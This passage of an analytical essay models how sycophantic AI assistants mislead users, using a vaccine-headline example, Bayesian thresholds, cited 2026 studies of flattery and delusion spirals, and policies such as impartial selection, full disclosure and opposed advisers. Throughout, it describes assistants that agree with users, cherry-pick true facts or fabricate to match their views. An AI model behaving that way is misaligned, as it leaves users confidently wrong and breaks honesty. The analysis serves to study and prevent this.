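The thresholds therefore don't depend on the somewhat artificial assumption that the user voices each view exactly as often as her credence suggests. They require only that a nearly certain user nearly always says what she thinks. But how she chooses which view to voice does affect how many users go wrong. If she always voices the view she finds likelier, and picks at random only at exactly 50%, the tipping point for a full-time factual sycophant rises from 29% to 50%, and the share of users who end up permanently wrong rises from about 15% to about 26%. This happens because she no longer voices occasional doubts about her own opinion, which would give the assistant a chance to support the other side.

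The user never settles, for example, if the assistant always argues against her. If it picks the headline that best opposes the view she has just voiced, her average step is 0.68 after she voices doubts and −0.28 after she says that vaccines are safe. Her credence in the truth then goes up and down forever, with a long-run average of about 71%, so she never becomes permanently certain of either the truth or a falsehood.

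### Ranking the features

The worst position for a naive user of the full-time factual sycophant is near-certainty that vaccines are dangerous. We can compare the features by starting from that position and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Her average step, in units of one original headline |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| She knows how the assistant chooses | +0.29 |
| The assistant tosses a coin to decide which view to support | +0.20 |
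| It has only one headline to report | +0.20 |
| Headlines point to the truth 80% of the time | +0.96 |
| It has ten headlines to choose from | −0.99 |

The most important cause of the drift is the user's mistaken view of the assistant. If she weighs each reply correctly, the standard theory implies that the replies never move her away from the truth on average. No other single change guarantees this for every kind of assistant.

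The next most important feature is that the feedback depends on the view the user voices, because only this explains why users split. An assistant that picks a side by coin toss, and then chooses headlines just as selectively to support it, is no worse than an impartial one when it has two headlines to choose from. Even if the assistant fabricates at random, the average step is 0.2(1 − π), which is positive as long as it sometimes reports real news, so it cannot trap her.

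Freedom to select what to say matters almost as much. It arguably matters more to someone who cares about error more than about division, since a propagandist needs it too. The assistant can get this freedom by fabricating facts or by drawing on a large supply of true ones, so a ban on falsehoods achieves less as that supply grows.

Weak facts and repeated rounds come last because they only affect how much drift the other features can cause. A naive user needs at least twelve replies to go from 50% to 99% confidence, so a short exchange can cause only limited drift. The effect of further rounds depends on the other features. More rounds eventually correct her mistakes below the threshold but can entrench them above it.

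### Assistants that change during the conversation

All of these calculations hold π constant, but a real assistant's behavior may depend on the user's reactions. In a 2026 model by Paul Gallacher, the assistant's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), the two-way influence between user and assistant speeds up the spiral, and sycophancy can arise from this loop itself.

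The thresholds suggest why this drift could be dangerous. A fabricating assistant at π = 0.1 causes only temporary errors. If users reward its agreement and π rises to 0.2, permanent error becomes possible, and users who are wrong at that point may stay wrong. Testing the assistant at the start of the conversation would not have revealed this risk.

The assistant may also have a wrong model of its own situation. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory of misspecified learning to an AI system that learns from the rewards it receives. With a correct model, the system would settle on honesty whenever honest replies were more likely to be rewarded. With a misspecified model, honesty is the only stable outcome when honest replies are rewarded more than half the time and sycophantic replies less than half. If honest replies were rewarded 90% of the time and sycophantic replies 70%, the system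 might not settle on honesty even though it would be the better strategy.

An assistant can also get feedback from its own earlier messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which studies conversations between people and chatbots, found initial evidence that each side amplifies the other's false beliefs. But the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the effect of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. Developers have worked to make their models more consistent, and the paper calls this consistency "a double-edged sword".

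The sycophants in the simulations respond only to what the user has just said. Suppose instead that a full-time factual sycophant with two headlines keeps supporting whichever view the user voices first. If she first voices doubts, her average step is −0.28 in every later round, even if she starts to change her mind. Everyone who first voices doubts then becomes certain of the falsehood. This happens to half of the users who start at 50%, compared with about one in seven when the assistant follows their changes of opinion. Consistency could therefore make a factual sycophant as harmful as a fabricating one, even with only two headlines to choose from.

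### A taste for flattery

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow their approach from physics. They track H, the logarithm of the user's odds on the delusional view, as it changes continuously. In the simplest case, where she has no initial tilt towards either view and receives no outside evidence, the equation is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The left side is the speed at which her belief changes. The term aH pushes her further in the direction she already leans. The term 2r sinh H pulls her back towards 50%, gently at first and then very strongly, because sinh H is close to H near zero and grows exponentially after that. The constant r measures how readily she switches between the two views without the assistant. The gain a is how strongly the assistant echoes her multiplied by how much she loves flattery.

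When a is below 2r, the pull is stronger than the push, so she returns to 50% from any starting point. Above 2r, 50% becomes unstable and she settles on one side or the other. Just above the critical gain, these two resting points are close to 50%, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as extreme. The equation implies that she settles at about 90% when the gain is twice its critical value, and at 99% only when it is nearly eleven times that value.

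This model does not describe a perfectly rational user, because a love of flattery is not evidence about anything. A rational user's love of flattery would be zero, so a would be zero and the assistant's echo would have no effect on her. Even below the critical gain, a user in this model who has become 80% sure of something slides back to 50% without new evidence, while a Bayesian would stay at 80%. Ghosh and colleagues' claim that she "acts as a rational Bayesian integrator" there is therefore not quite right. The naive user in the vaccine example is closer to the ideal, and she can be misled even with no love of flattery.

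In a version of the model closer to her situation, the assistant supplies real sources but picks them to match her current view. The weight she gives those sources acts as an additional gain, which can exceed 2r even if she dislikes flattery. In this version she goes wrong because she trusts selected evidence, as the naive user does.

Ghosh and colleagues also find that strong, genuine outside evidence can free a trapped user. The amount she would need can be estimated from the average step. A user who is convinced that vaccines are dangerous loses, on average, 0.28 of a headline per reply to the full-time factual sycophant with two headlines, and gains 0.2 from every headline she reads in an impartial source. Two impartial headlines per reply are therefore enough to correct her belief eventually. With a full-time fabricating sycophant, she would need more than five per reply.

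## Whether a suspicious user can detect flattery and correct for it

A user who has heard that assistants flatter people usually doesn't know how often hers does it. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations starts with a uniform prior over the sycophancy rate π. After each reply, she uses Bayes' rule to update her credences about vaccines and π jointly. She also knows how the assistant picks a sycophantic reply. It chooses the one that would best persuade a naive user, without accounting for her suspicion.

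### How much agreement is worth to her

Suppose a suspicious user voices doubts about vaccines to an assistant that may fabricate, and it agrees. Averaged over all values of π, the assistant has an 80% chance of agreeing if vaccines are dangerous and a 70% chance if they are safe, so her odds that they are dangerous rise by a factor of about 1.14. A reply that contradicts her still gets its full weight, raising her odds that vaccines are safe by a factor of 1.5.

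Later agreement is worth less, because it also persuades her that π is high. If she voices doubts n times and the assistant agrees every time, her odds that vaccines are dangerous are multiplied by

∫(0.6 + 0.4π)^n dπ / ∫(0.4 + 0.6π)^n dπ = 1.5 × (1 − 0.6^(n+1)) / (1 − 0.4^(n+1))

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is always below 1.5. However long the assistant goes on agreeing, it moves her less than a single impartial headline would, and if she started at 50% she never gets to 60%.

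A factual sycophant, by contrast, can agree with her only if it has a true headline that supports her view, so its agreement is always some evidence for that view. The table shows her credence in a view that she voices every time, if she starts at 50% and the assistant has two headlines to choose from.

| Agreeable replies in a row | Naive user | Informed user, factual assistant | Informed user, fabricating assistant |
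|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 53% |
| 5 | 88% | 82% | 59% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 99% | just under 60% |

### How often informed users reach confident error

In the simulations, informed users fell into confident error much less often than naive users at every sycophancy rate π. Chandra and colleagues' graph of the rates for informed users goes up only to 1.5%, while their graph for naive users goes up to 60%. On average, informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their assistant was. They became increasingly confident of the truth when π was low and stayed near 50% confidence when it was high.

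But confident error was still significantly more common with a fabricating assistant than with an impartial one at values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate fell again from π = 0.6, because flattery that frequent is easy to detect. The formula above shows that at π = 1, when the assistant never contradicts the user, she can't get past 60%, so confident error is impossible. She can become 99% sure of a falsehood only if some replies contradict her and make the assistant look partly impartial.

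With a factual assistant, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. For informed users, a flattering assistant was therefore more dangerous when it was factual than when it made things up, the reverse of the result for naive users. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than inventions. The table also suggests that even a user who has correctly detected the flattery should keep learning from true headlines, so an unlucky run of them can still mislead her, whereas she can ignore an assistant that makes things up.

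In the baseline, the assistant is impartial, but the informed user is too suspicious of it. She gives its first agreeable reply a weight of 1.14 when the correct weight is 1.5. This probably makes her slower to reach 99% on either side, so part of the increase above the baseline may come from the baseline being lower than a well-informed user's would be.

### The trace that flattery leaves

To detect flattery, the user has to notice how closely the replies follow what she says. A fabricating sycophant is more likely to give an alarming reply when the user has voiced doubts about vaccines than when she has said they are safe, and the difference in probability is exactly π. This difference is the same whether or not vaccines are safe, so it measures only flattery.

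A factual sycophant with two headlines to choose from produces a difference of only 0.48π, because it has a choice only when the headlines disagree. The user would need roughly four times as many replies to detect a difference half as large. This supports Chandra and colleagues' suggestion, but only when the sycophant has few facts to choose from. With ten headlines the difference is 0.99π, so selection from many facts is almost as easy to detect as fabrication.

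She can measure the difference only if she voices both views. Suppose she voices doubts in every round, and 70% of the replies from a possible fabricator are alarming. She should expect this if vaccines are dangerous and π is 0.25, but also if they are safe and π is 0.5. The two explanations fit equally well however many replies she gets. If she said instead that vaccines are safe, she should expect 55% of the replies to be reassuring if vaccines are dangerous and π is 0.25, and 80% if they are safe and π is 0.5. About thirty replies to that statement would usually be enough to decide between the two explanations.

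The simulated user runs this test without intending to, because she voices each view with a probability equal to her credence in it. But she runs it less often as she becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she says they are safe in about one round in a hundred.

The test also fails if the assistant keeps supporting the view she voiced first. Suppose she first voiced doubts about vaccines and the assistant fabricates all its replies. It will give her an alarming reply even when she says that vaccines are safe. Because the reply contradicts her, she will assume it is impartial and give it full weight. Under the simulation's rules, she would eventually become certain of whichever view she voiced first. Knowing that an assistant may be sycophantic therefore does little to protect her if she is wrong about the form the sycophancy takes.

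Not knowing which replies are flattery hurts a user much less than not knowing how many are. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner who sees where each signal came from with one who sees only the signals. Both know the overall mix of sources. If no source points away from the truth and the average source is at least ε from being useless, the second learner needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data to do as well as the first. The result covers fabricated replies, which carry no information in either direction once the user has spoken. If the assistant fabricates and π is known to be 0.5, the user needs about one and a half times as many replies as someone who could see which ones were flattery. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) reaches a similar result for rumors that people sometimes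 garble as they pass them on. A Bayesian who hears enough of them learns the truth, provided she knows how errors in one direction compare with errors in the other.

### The limit of 1 in 99 when π is unknown

The limit of 1 in 99 on confident error was for a user who starts at 50% and knows π. The informed user doesn't know π, so she averages over its possible values, weighted by her prior, when she compares how probable the replies are if vaccines are dangerous with how probable they are if vaccines are safe. The argument behind the limit still works for her, but only if π is drawn at random from that prior. So the limit applies to her average chance of confident error across all sycophancy rates, and her chance at one particular rate can be higher.

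Averaged over her prior, a suspicious user's chance of confident error is at most 1/99, so it cannot be much higher over a wide range of flattery rates. The rates from 0.1 to 0.5, where Chandra and colleagues found the effect for fabrication, make up 40% of her prior. Her average chance of confident error in that range is therefore at most 1/99 divided by 0.4, or about 2.5%. The simulated error rates are all under 1.5%, well below this limit.

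A different prior can weaken the protection considerably. If the user assigns only a 5% probability to the range of sycophancy rates that contains the true one, her average chance of error within that range could be as high as 20%. The naive user is the extreme case, because she assigns zero probability to all sycophantic assistants, so the limit on error gives her no protection.

Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, found a similar dependence on priors in a medical setting. They simulated a perfect Bayesian decision maker who learns from a statistical model's predictions about patients. In one example, a clinician expects treated patients to live for 6 to 12 months and believes the model was trained on treated patients. The model then predicts that a new patient will live for two months. The clinician can conclude either that some patients in the training data went untreated,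 in which case treatment may still help, or that the treatment works less well than she thought. In the simulations, one mistaken prior belief was enough to make outcomes worse than with no predictions, even though the statistical model was sound.

The informed user's errors also don't last. The same argument applies to thresholds above 99%, and the limit shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so her confidence in a falsehood has zero probability of approaching 100%. She therefore keeps voicing the true view occasionally. Unless the assistant fabricates everything, its replies to both views eventually reveal π, and then the truth. This holds for all sycophancy rates except possibly a set to which her prior assigns zero probability. By contrast, a naive user can stay wrong forever if π is above 1/6.

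"Spiraling" is thus a misleading word for what happens to this user. Sycophancy makes a rare error somewhat more common, and the feedback contributes to this, since at most values of π an assistant that fabricated at random misled informed users significantly less often than the sycophant did. (This difference did not hold at π = 0.8 and above, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to random fabrications being harder to detect.) But her errors mostly come from runs of bad luck that she failed to correct for despite her suspicion, and she recovers from them. Chandra and colleagues are right that awareness does not reduce the risk to that of an impartial assistant, but their results give little support to the stronger claim that an ideal reasoner who knows about flattery will be drawn steadily into delusion.

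### Doubt that never resolves

That recovery depends on whether she can eventually work out π. If she can't, rational people may disagree forever about the same evidence.

For the user who only voices doubts and hears alarming replies 70% of the time, two explanations fit the replies equally well, so her final credence depends on how plausible she found each value of π at the start. If she began 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous and thought all values of π equally likely, she settles at 60%. A more trusting user, whose prior for π declines steadily to zero at π = 1, settles at 69%. A more suspicious one, whose prior rises steadily from zero at π = 0, settles at 43%. All three have heard the same replies and made no mistakes, and more replies will not make their credences converge.

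If people know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis, standard results imply that their beliefs eventually merge. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that even vanishingly small doubts about those probabilities can leave a substantial disagreement that never goes away.

The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the idea with an example from the article. The numbers here are added for illustration. Two readers follow the same news source. The first expects 60% of its reports to point to the truth, and the second expects 70%. Each is 99% sure of being right to within a percentage point and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the source is useless, meaning that its share of alarming reports could be anything and does not depend on the truth.

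Suppose that in the long run 60% of the reports are alarming. The first reader expected 60% if vaccines are dangerous, so her odds that they are dangerous rise by a factor of almost 5,000, and her probability goes from 50% to 99.98%. The second reader expected either 70% or 30%. Since 60% fits neither, he concludes that the source is useless and stays at 50%. If both had started with less doubt about the source, say 0.1%, the first would have ended up even surer and the second still would not have moved.

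Such a split involves no flattery and is compatible with the martingale property, since neither reader could have expected beforehand to move in a particular direction. Warning people about an agreeable assistant's sycophancy might likewise fail to bring them to the same view, even if they all reasoned perfectly. One person may take a warning to mean that the assistant flatters occasionally, another that it can't be trusted at all, and their later conversations may never show either of them to be wrong.

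### Whether she misleads the people she talks to

Konigsberg argues that users who protect themselves from flattery can still pass on its effects to others. In his simulations, fewer than 0.2% of informed users ended the conversation confident in a false belief at any sycophancy rate, which is at most two users out of the 800 to 1,500 conversations run at each rate. But when informed users then talked to someone else, they passed on nearly as much "contagion" as naive users did.

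| Sycophancy rate of the fabricating assistant | Contagion from naive users | Contagion from informed users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.8 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| 1 | 11.4 points | 9.8 points |

Konigsberg summarizes this as 85 to 95% of the naive users' rate, and compares the informed user to someone who spreads an infection without symptoms. People discount what a deluded friend says because it sounds wrong, but the informed user's bias is moderate enough to go unnoticed.

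But the listener in his model gives every report its full weight, no matter how odd the speaker's beliefs are, so the explanation cannot account for the numbers.

He formally defines contagion as the expected absolute gap between the listener's final credence and what it would have been if the user's assistant had been impartial. His simulations instead use the difference between the average credences in the two cases. Under either measure, a listener who learns nothing counts as infected, because she would have learned something from a user with an impartial assistant.

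At π = 1 this accounts for the whole effect. The assistant's replies then provide no evidence about vaccines, so an informed user who starts at 50% stays close to 50% and is as likely to end slightly above it as slightly below. On average, she reports alarming and reassuring items to her listener equally often, so a listener who also starts at 50% ends with an average credence of 50%. The 9.8 points are a missed gain, since a user who had never spoken to any assistant and was still undecided would have scored the same.

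Naive users at π = 1 also leave their listeners at 50% on average, but for a different reason. About half the users are certain of the falsehood and half of the truth. Ten reports from a user certain of the falsehood lower a listener from 50% to about 35% on average, and ten from a user certain of the truth raise her to about 65%. These shifts cancel, so the listeners' average is nearly the same whether the population is split into two camps or mostly undecided.

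When informed users talked to a factual sycophant, Konigsberg found no significant contagion, and at several rates the listener ended up slightly closer to the truth than in the baseline. He treats this pattern as unexpected, but it fits the reading above, because an informed user can learn about as much from a factual sycophant as from an impartial assistant and so can pass on about as much to the listener.

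Lost learning is still a harm. People learn from their friends, and if an assistant leaves its users no wiser, those users have less to share. Konigsberg may well be right that the harm reaches people who never used the assistant. But his simulations do not show that careful users spread false beliefs at nearly the rate of careless ones. A better test would compare the share of each group's listeners who end up further from the truth than they started.

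### Whether people use what they know about a source

When the informed user suspects flattery, they discount what the assistant says by exactly the right amount. Real people may suspect flattery without discounting anything. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks, like Eugene Torres, came to suspect flattery but kept believing what the chatbot told him. They also cite several studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became more skeptical, while others found it acceptable or even welcome. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

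Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested whether information about an AI system changes how people weigh its advice. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the way evidence comes about.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of earning a bonus.

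About half the participants received no information about the assistant. The others learned how its developers had trained it and that it was right about 76% of the time. In every round, they also saw that it correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Bayes' rule requires these figures, yet participants with and without them revised their answers in much the same way, and their final answers were about equally accurate.

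The informed group may not have absorbed the information. They had been told that the assistant was right 76% of the time, but when asked afterwards how often it had been right, they answered 68% on average, almost the same as the other group's 67%.

Both groups also departed from Bayes' rule in ways relevant to flattery. By the published figures, the advice "More likely Over 21" has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. It should move someone from 45% to 69%, but participants near 45% moved by only about 8 points. It should move someone from 2.5% to about 7%, but participants who started there moved to 32% on average. It should move someone from 70% to 87%, but once participants were above about 62%, advice that agreed with them had no detectable effect on average. The assistant and the participant judged the same photograph, so the advice was not fully independent evidence, and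 the correct shifts may be smaller.

The participants gave agreement less weight than the naive user does, and were far more influenced by strong contradiction. If people treated a chatbot's replies this way, agreement alone would rarely bring them to 99%. But the assistant in the experiment gave a verdict without facts or arguments, and its verdict did not depend on what the participant had said, so there was no flattery to detect. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that giving people accurate figures about a source does not ensure that they use them.

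## Which response policies prevent the drift

A suspicious user has to work out from the replies how often her assistant flatters her. The developer is in a better position because it controls the response policy. Several policies provably stop or limit the drift, though they protect different users and have different drawbacks.

Most of the proofs depend on the number 1.5, by which the naive user multiplies her odds after every headline. This multiplier is correct only if the headlines that reach her point to the truth three times in five. A developer can prevent the drift by choosing replies that meet this condition, giving her the information she needs to find the right multiplier, or keeping flattery rare enough for real news to outweigh it.

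### Choosing facts without regard to what they show

The simplest safe policy is the impartial one in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the assistant picks one of the day's headlines at random and reports it accurately. The naive user already assumes that the assistant does this, so under this policy she is correctly informed about it. She therefore cannot expect to drift, and if she starts at 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99.

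She also learns the truth eventually. The proof in Batista and Griffiths uses logarithms. After n examples, the logarithm of her credence in a hypothesis h is, apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis,

log p(h) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h)

When the examples come from the world and n is large, the sum is approximately n times the average of log p(d | h) over such examples. That average is highest for the hypothesis that predicts them best. If one hypothesis is exactly right, its lead over each rival that makes different predictions grows in proportion to n, and her credence in it approaches 1.

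Random choice is stricter than necessary. Suppose the user says she is worried about allergic reactions, and the assistant gives her that day's headline on allergic reactions, whatever it turns out to be. Let r(i | v) be the probability that the assistant picks topic i after she has voiced view v. The probability that she hears a headline on topic i pointing in direction x is then

r(i | v) × p(x | H)

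where H is the true state of the world. The first factor is the same whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. The assistant can therefore suit its topics to her interests, and even to her opinions, as long as it chooses before looking at which way the facts point. This makes the policy much more practical, since few people want random facts in reply to a question.

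A policy can ignore the user's view and still cause drift. A propagandist that chooses between two headlines and always prefers an alarming one ignores what the user says, but it still makes every naive user certain that vaccines are dangerous, because the headlines it picks no longer point to the truth three times in five.

The choice of topic can also introduce a slant. An assistant that looks only for reports of vaccine injuries will find some, whether or not vaccines are safe. The proof assumes that headlines on every topic are equally likely to point to the truth, or at least that the user knows how that likelihood differs between topics.

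The drawback is that the user learns slowly. She needs about sixty headlines on average to become 99% sure of the truth, and each day the assistant withholds relevant facts that it could have reported.

### Reporting every relevant fact

An assistant that passes on all of the day's headlines cannot select among them. The probability of the whole batch is the product of the probabilities of its headlines, which doesn't depend on the sycophancy rate π or the user's view. A naive user who multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each headline is therefore again updating correctly. With ten headlines a day, reassuring headlines outnumber alarming ones by two a day on average, so she needs about six days to become 99% sure of the truth instead of sixty.

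This policy requires someone to decide which facts are relevant, and the facts must be separate pieces of evidence, so two newspapers' accounts of the same study should count once. The user must also take in everything she receives, which is the hardest condition to meet on a question with thousands of relevant reports.

In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has a number of facts about a product and can conceal them but not misstate them. If the buyer can absorb only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that every fact she didn't hear is no more favorable than the worst one she did.

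A naive user doesn't account for how the assistant selects what it reports. Suppose she has voiced doubts about vaccines, and a sycophantic assistant with ten headlines reports the three that best support her. Even if vaccines are safe, all three will be alarming 83% of the time. She then multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 for each headline, or about 3.4 in total (1.5³), when the correct multiplier is about 1.2.

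A count would take less of her attention. If the assistant tells her that six of today's headlines were reassuring and four were alarming, she learns as much as she would from reading all ten, because only the difference between the two counts matters. But this works because every headline in the example has the same weight. Real facts differ in strength, and an assistant that decides how much weight to give each one can favor her view.

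### Publishing the selection rule

A developer can also leave the replies unchanged and tell users how the assistant chooses them. A user who knows the rule can calculate the right multiplier for each reply, so the martingale property and the limit of 1 in 99 hold for her, by the same proof as for any correctly informed user.

The published rule must include π, the number of facts the assistant had to choose from, and whether it ever invents things. The user must also do the calculation. A naive user who ignores the published rule gains nothing from it, and the participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment made little use of accurate figures about their AI adviser. The assistant could help by adding the relevant figure to its reply. For example, it might say that it would have found an alarming headline on 99% of days even if vaccines were safe.

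Publication also can't restore information that the policy has destroyed. A user who knows that her assistant always fabricates stays at 50%.

Some evidence suggests that a biased AI adviser can be easy to correct for once the user knows its bias. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in a game of "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that are free to send and the receiver cannot check. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to act on the true number. The prompt gave the model a reason to exaggerate, because its payoff was highest when the receiver's action exceeded the true number by a fixed amount b.

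The models usually sent the number plus b, whereas economic theory predicts vague messages in this game, such as "the number is in the upper half". When b was 0.01, 99.5% of their messages were within 0.002 of the number plus b. A receiver who knows b can subtract it and recover the number almost exactly, but one who takes the messages literally is wrong by b every time.

However, the prompt stated the bias as an exact number. Sycophancy emerges from training, so a developer has no written rule to publish and would first have to measure what the assistant does. If the developer published 50% when the real figure was 70%, even a careful user could drift towards a false belief.

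### A cap on the sycophancy rate

A naive user can recover from a limited amount of flattery. If π is below the threshold for permanent error (5/12 for a factual sycophant with two headlines, 1/6 for a fabricating one), her average step is towards the truth at every credence. By the law of large numbers, headlines pointing to the truth then outnumber the others by an ever larger margin, and her credence in the truth approaches 1 unless she started out completely certain of the falsehood.

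This guarantee applies only to the belief she ends up with, so she can still become confident of the falsehood on the way. Suppose a developer caps π at 10%, which is below both thresholds. Of the users who start at 50%, about 3.3% will still become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point if the assistant fabricates, and 1.3% if it is factual, compared with 0.8% for an impartial assistant. To keep naive users within the limit of 1 in 99, the developer would have to cap π at a little under 2% for a fabricating assistant and about 5% for a factual one with two headlines.

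The cap must also hold for every user and topic, and an average can hide large differences. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are shares of conversations, not values of π, but they show how much sycophancy can vary by topic.

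The thresholds depend on how the assistant treats a user who is nearly certain of a falsehood, and assistants seem to flatter such users most. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that models were more sycophantic when a user said "I am convinced" than when she said "I believe", and less so when she made the same claim as a plain statement. A developer who tests only with mild opinions would therefore underestimate how often the assistant flatters users who are nearly certain.

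### Advisers with opposed aims

Courts let partisan lawyers argue each side of a case, and the same idea can protect a user. Suppose two advisers see the same ten headlines. One wants the user to be as confident as possible that vaccines are safe, and the other wants the opposite. Both can withhold headlines but cannot alter them.

Every reassuring headline raises a naive user's odds that vaccines are safe, so the first adviser reports all of those. The second reports all the alarming ones because each lowers her odds. Together they report every headline, so she ends up with the same credence as if an honest assistant had given her the full list, even if she is not suspicious of either adviser.

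Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this kind of competition works. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some adviser wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But advisers with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce how much sophistication and prior knowledge she needs, as in the vaccine example.

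Two agreeable assistants both support whichever view the user voices, so they are not opposed in this sense. If she checks one assistant's flattering answer with the other, the other will probably agree with her too. Competition between AI companies for users' approval therefore doesn't provide this safeguard. A developer would have to build in the opposition, for instance by assigning one assistant to each side.

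Giving each side equal space can also waste most of the information. Suppose each adviser can report only one of the ten headlines. Almost every day, at least one headline is alarming and at least one is reassuring, so the user hears one of each and they cancel out. She learns something only on the rare days when all ten agree and one adviser has nothing to report.

The table compares these arrangements for a naive user who is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous, when they are in fact safe. There are ten headlines a day, and a step of +1 is one headline's worth of movement towards the truth.

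| What she hears each day | Average step |
|---|---|
| The three headlines that best support her view | −2.56 |
| The one headline that best supports her view | −0.99 |
| One headline from each of two opposed advisers | +0.006 |
| One headline, picked at random | +0.20 |
| All ten headlines, from one assistant or from two opposed advisers | +2.00 |

When she sees one headline from each side, she does not drift towards the falsehood, but she learns over thirty times more slowly than when she sees a random headline.

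If the advisers could lie, each would report ten headlines for its own side every day. The two sets would cancel out, and she would learn nothing.

### When silence gives bad news away

Sometimes a single biased adviser is enough to inform a user accurately. Suppose she knows that her adviser wants her to fear vaccines, that he has exactly two headlines, and that he could report both. If he reports only one headline, and it is alarming, she can infer that the other is reassuring because he would otherwise have reported it too, so he gains nothing by hiding it.

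Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom showed that this reasoning can force a seller to disclose everything. In Milgrom's proof, x is what the seller knows about a product's quality and r(x) is the report he makes. He could always disclose x itself, so he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product:

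E[quality | r(x)] ≥ E[quality | x] for every x

But by the martingale property, each side of the inequality, averaged over everything the seller might know, equals the quality the buyer expected at the start. Since one side is never below the other and their averages are the same, the two sides must be equal. The seller's report therefore always leaves the buyer with the opinion she would have had under full disclosure.

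This result holds only under demanding conditions. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that fraud laws must be strong enough to stop sellers from lying, and disclosure must be free. The buyer must also know what the seller wants and draw the right conclusion from his silence, which a naive user does not do.

Above all, the user must be able to tell when the adviser is holding something back. Suppose the adviser who wants her to fear vaccines has two headlines on half of all days and only one on the rest, and she can't tell which days are which. When he reports a single alarming headline, he may be hiding a reassuring one or he may have nothing else. She should then multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by about 1.23, compared with 1 if she knew he had a second headline and 1.5 if she knew he didn't. Because she can't rule out that he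 had only one headline, he can now gain by hiding a reassuring one.

Users of AI assistants almost never know how many true reports an assistant could have mentioned on a topic such as vaccines, so they can infer very little from what it leaves out. A developer could help by having the assistant state how many relevant reports it found.

### Equal clarity on both sides

All of these guarantees assume that the user knows what each fact supports. If the evidence is ambiguous, Dorst's theorems allow a rational user to drift even when the assistant has told her everything.

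One remedy is to make the evidence equally clear on both sides. Suppose a user is undecided about vaccines, and the evidence is arranged so that exchanging "safe" and "dangerous" would change nothing about how easy it is to read. Let x be her average credence in the truth after she has heard it, which is then the same whichever side is true. Her average credence that vaccines are dangerous is

½ × x + ½ × (1 − x) = ½

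so she does not drift, even if she finds every item confusing.

In Dorst's model of arguments, the job candidate's confidence that she would get the job drifted from 50% to 53% because good arguments were easier to recognize than bad ones. If both were equally easy to recognize, she would be 58% sure of getting the job after a good argument and 42% sure after a bad one, which averages to 50%.

The symmetry argument works only for a user who starts at 50%. For other users, Dorst's results imply that some drift is possible whenever the evidence is at all ambiguous. Ruling out drift for every user requires evidence whose weight the user always knows. With such evidence, any update that meets Dorst's standard for rationality, the value of evidence, must have the martingale property.

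This policy can be difficult to carry out when one side's evidence is harder to explain. A statistical study of a million children is harder to understand than one child's severe allergic reaction. The assistant would have to explain the study better, since describing the reaction more vaguely would only throw information away. Clarity also depends on the reader. Someone who is good at spotting flaws in reassuring studies but bad at spotting them in alarming ones will not find the two sides equally clear, however carefully the assistant writes.

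### Why accuracy and warnings are not enough

A sycophantic assistant that reports only true headlines can still cause the drift, because when it has many to choose from, it can nearly always find one that supports the user's view, even if that view is false.

Warnings have a different weakness. Chandra and colleagues have in mind warnings from journalism, public messaging and labels that regulators might require on AI products. A user learns from such a warning that π may be above zero, but not its value or what form the flattery takes, so she is no better protected than the informed user in the simulations. A warning guarantees protection only if it is detailed enough to amount to publishing the selection rule.

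Both measures still help, and several of the other policies depend on accuracy.

### Rolling back a user's beliefs

Some researchers have proposed intervening on the user's beliefs rather than on the assistant's choice of facts. *Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) treats the problem as cheap talk by the user. Two people may each tell a chatbot, "I think my neighbor is watching me." One wants to find out whether it is true, and the other wants to hear that it is. Both send the same message and give up nothing by sending it, so a sycophantic assistant gives them the same agreeable reply.

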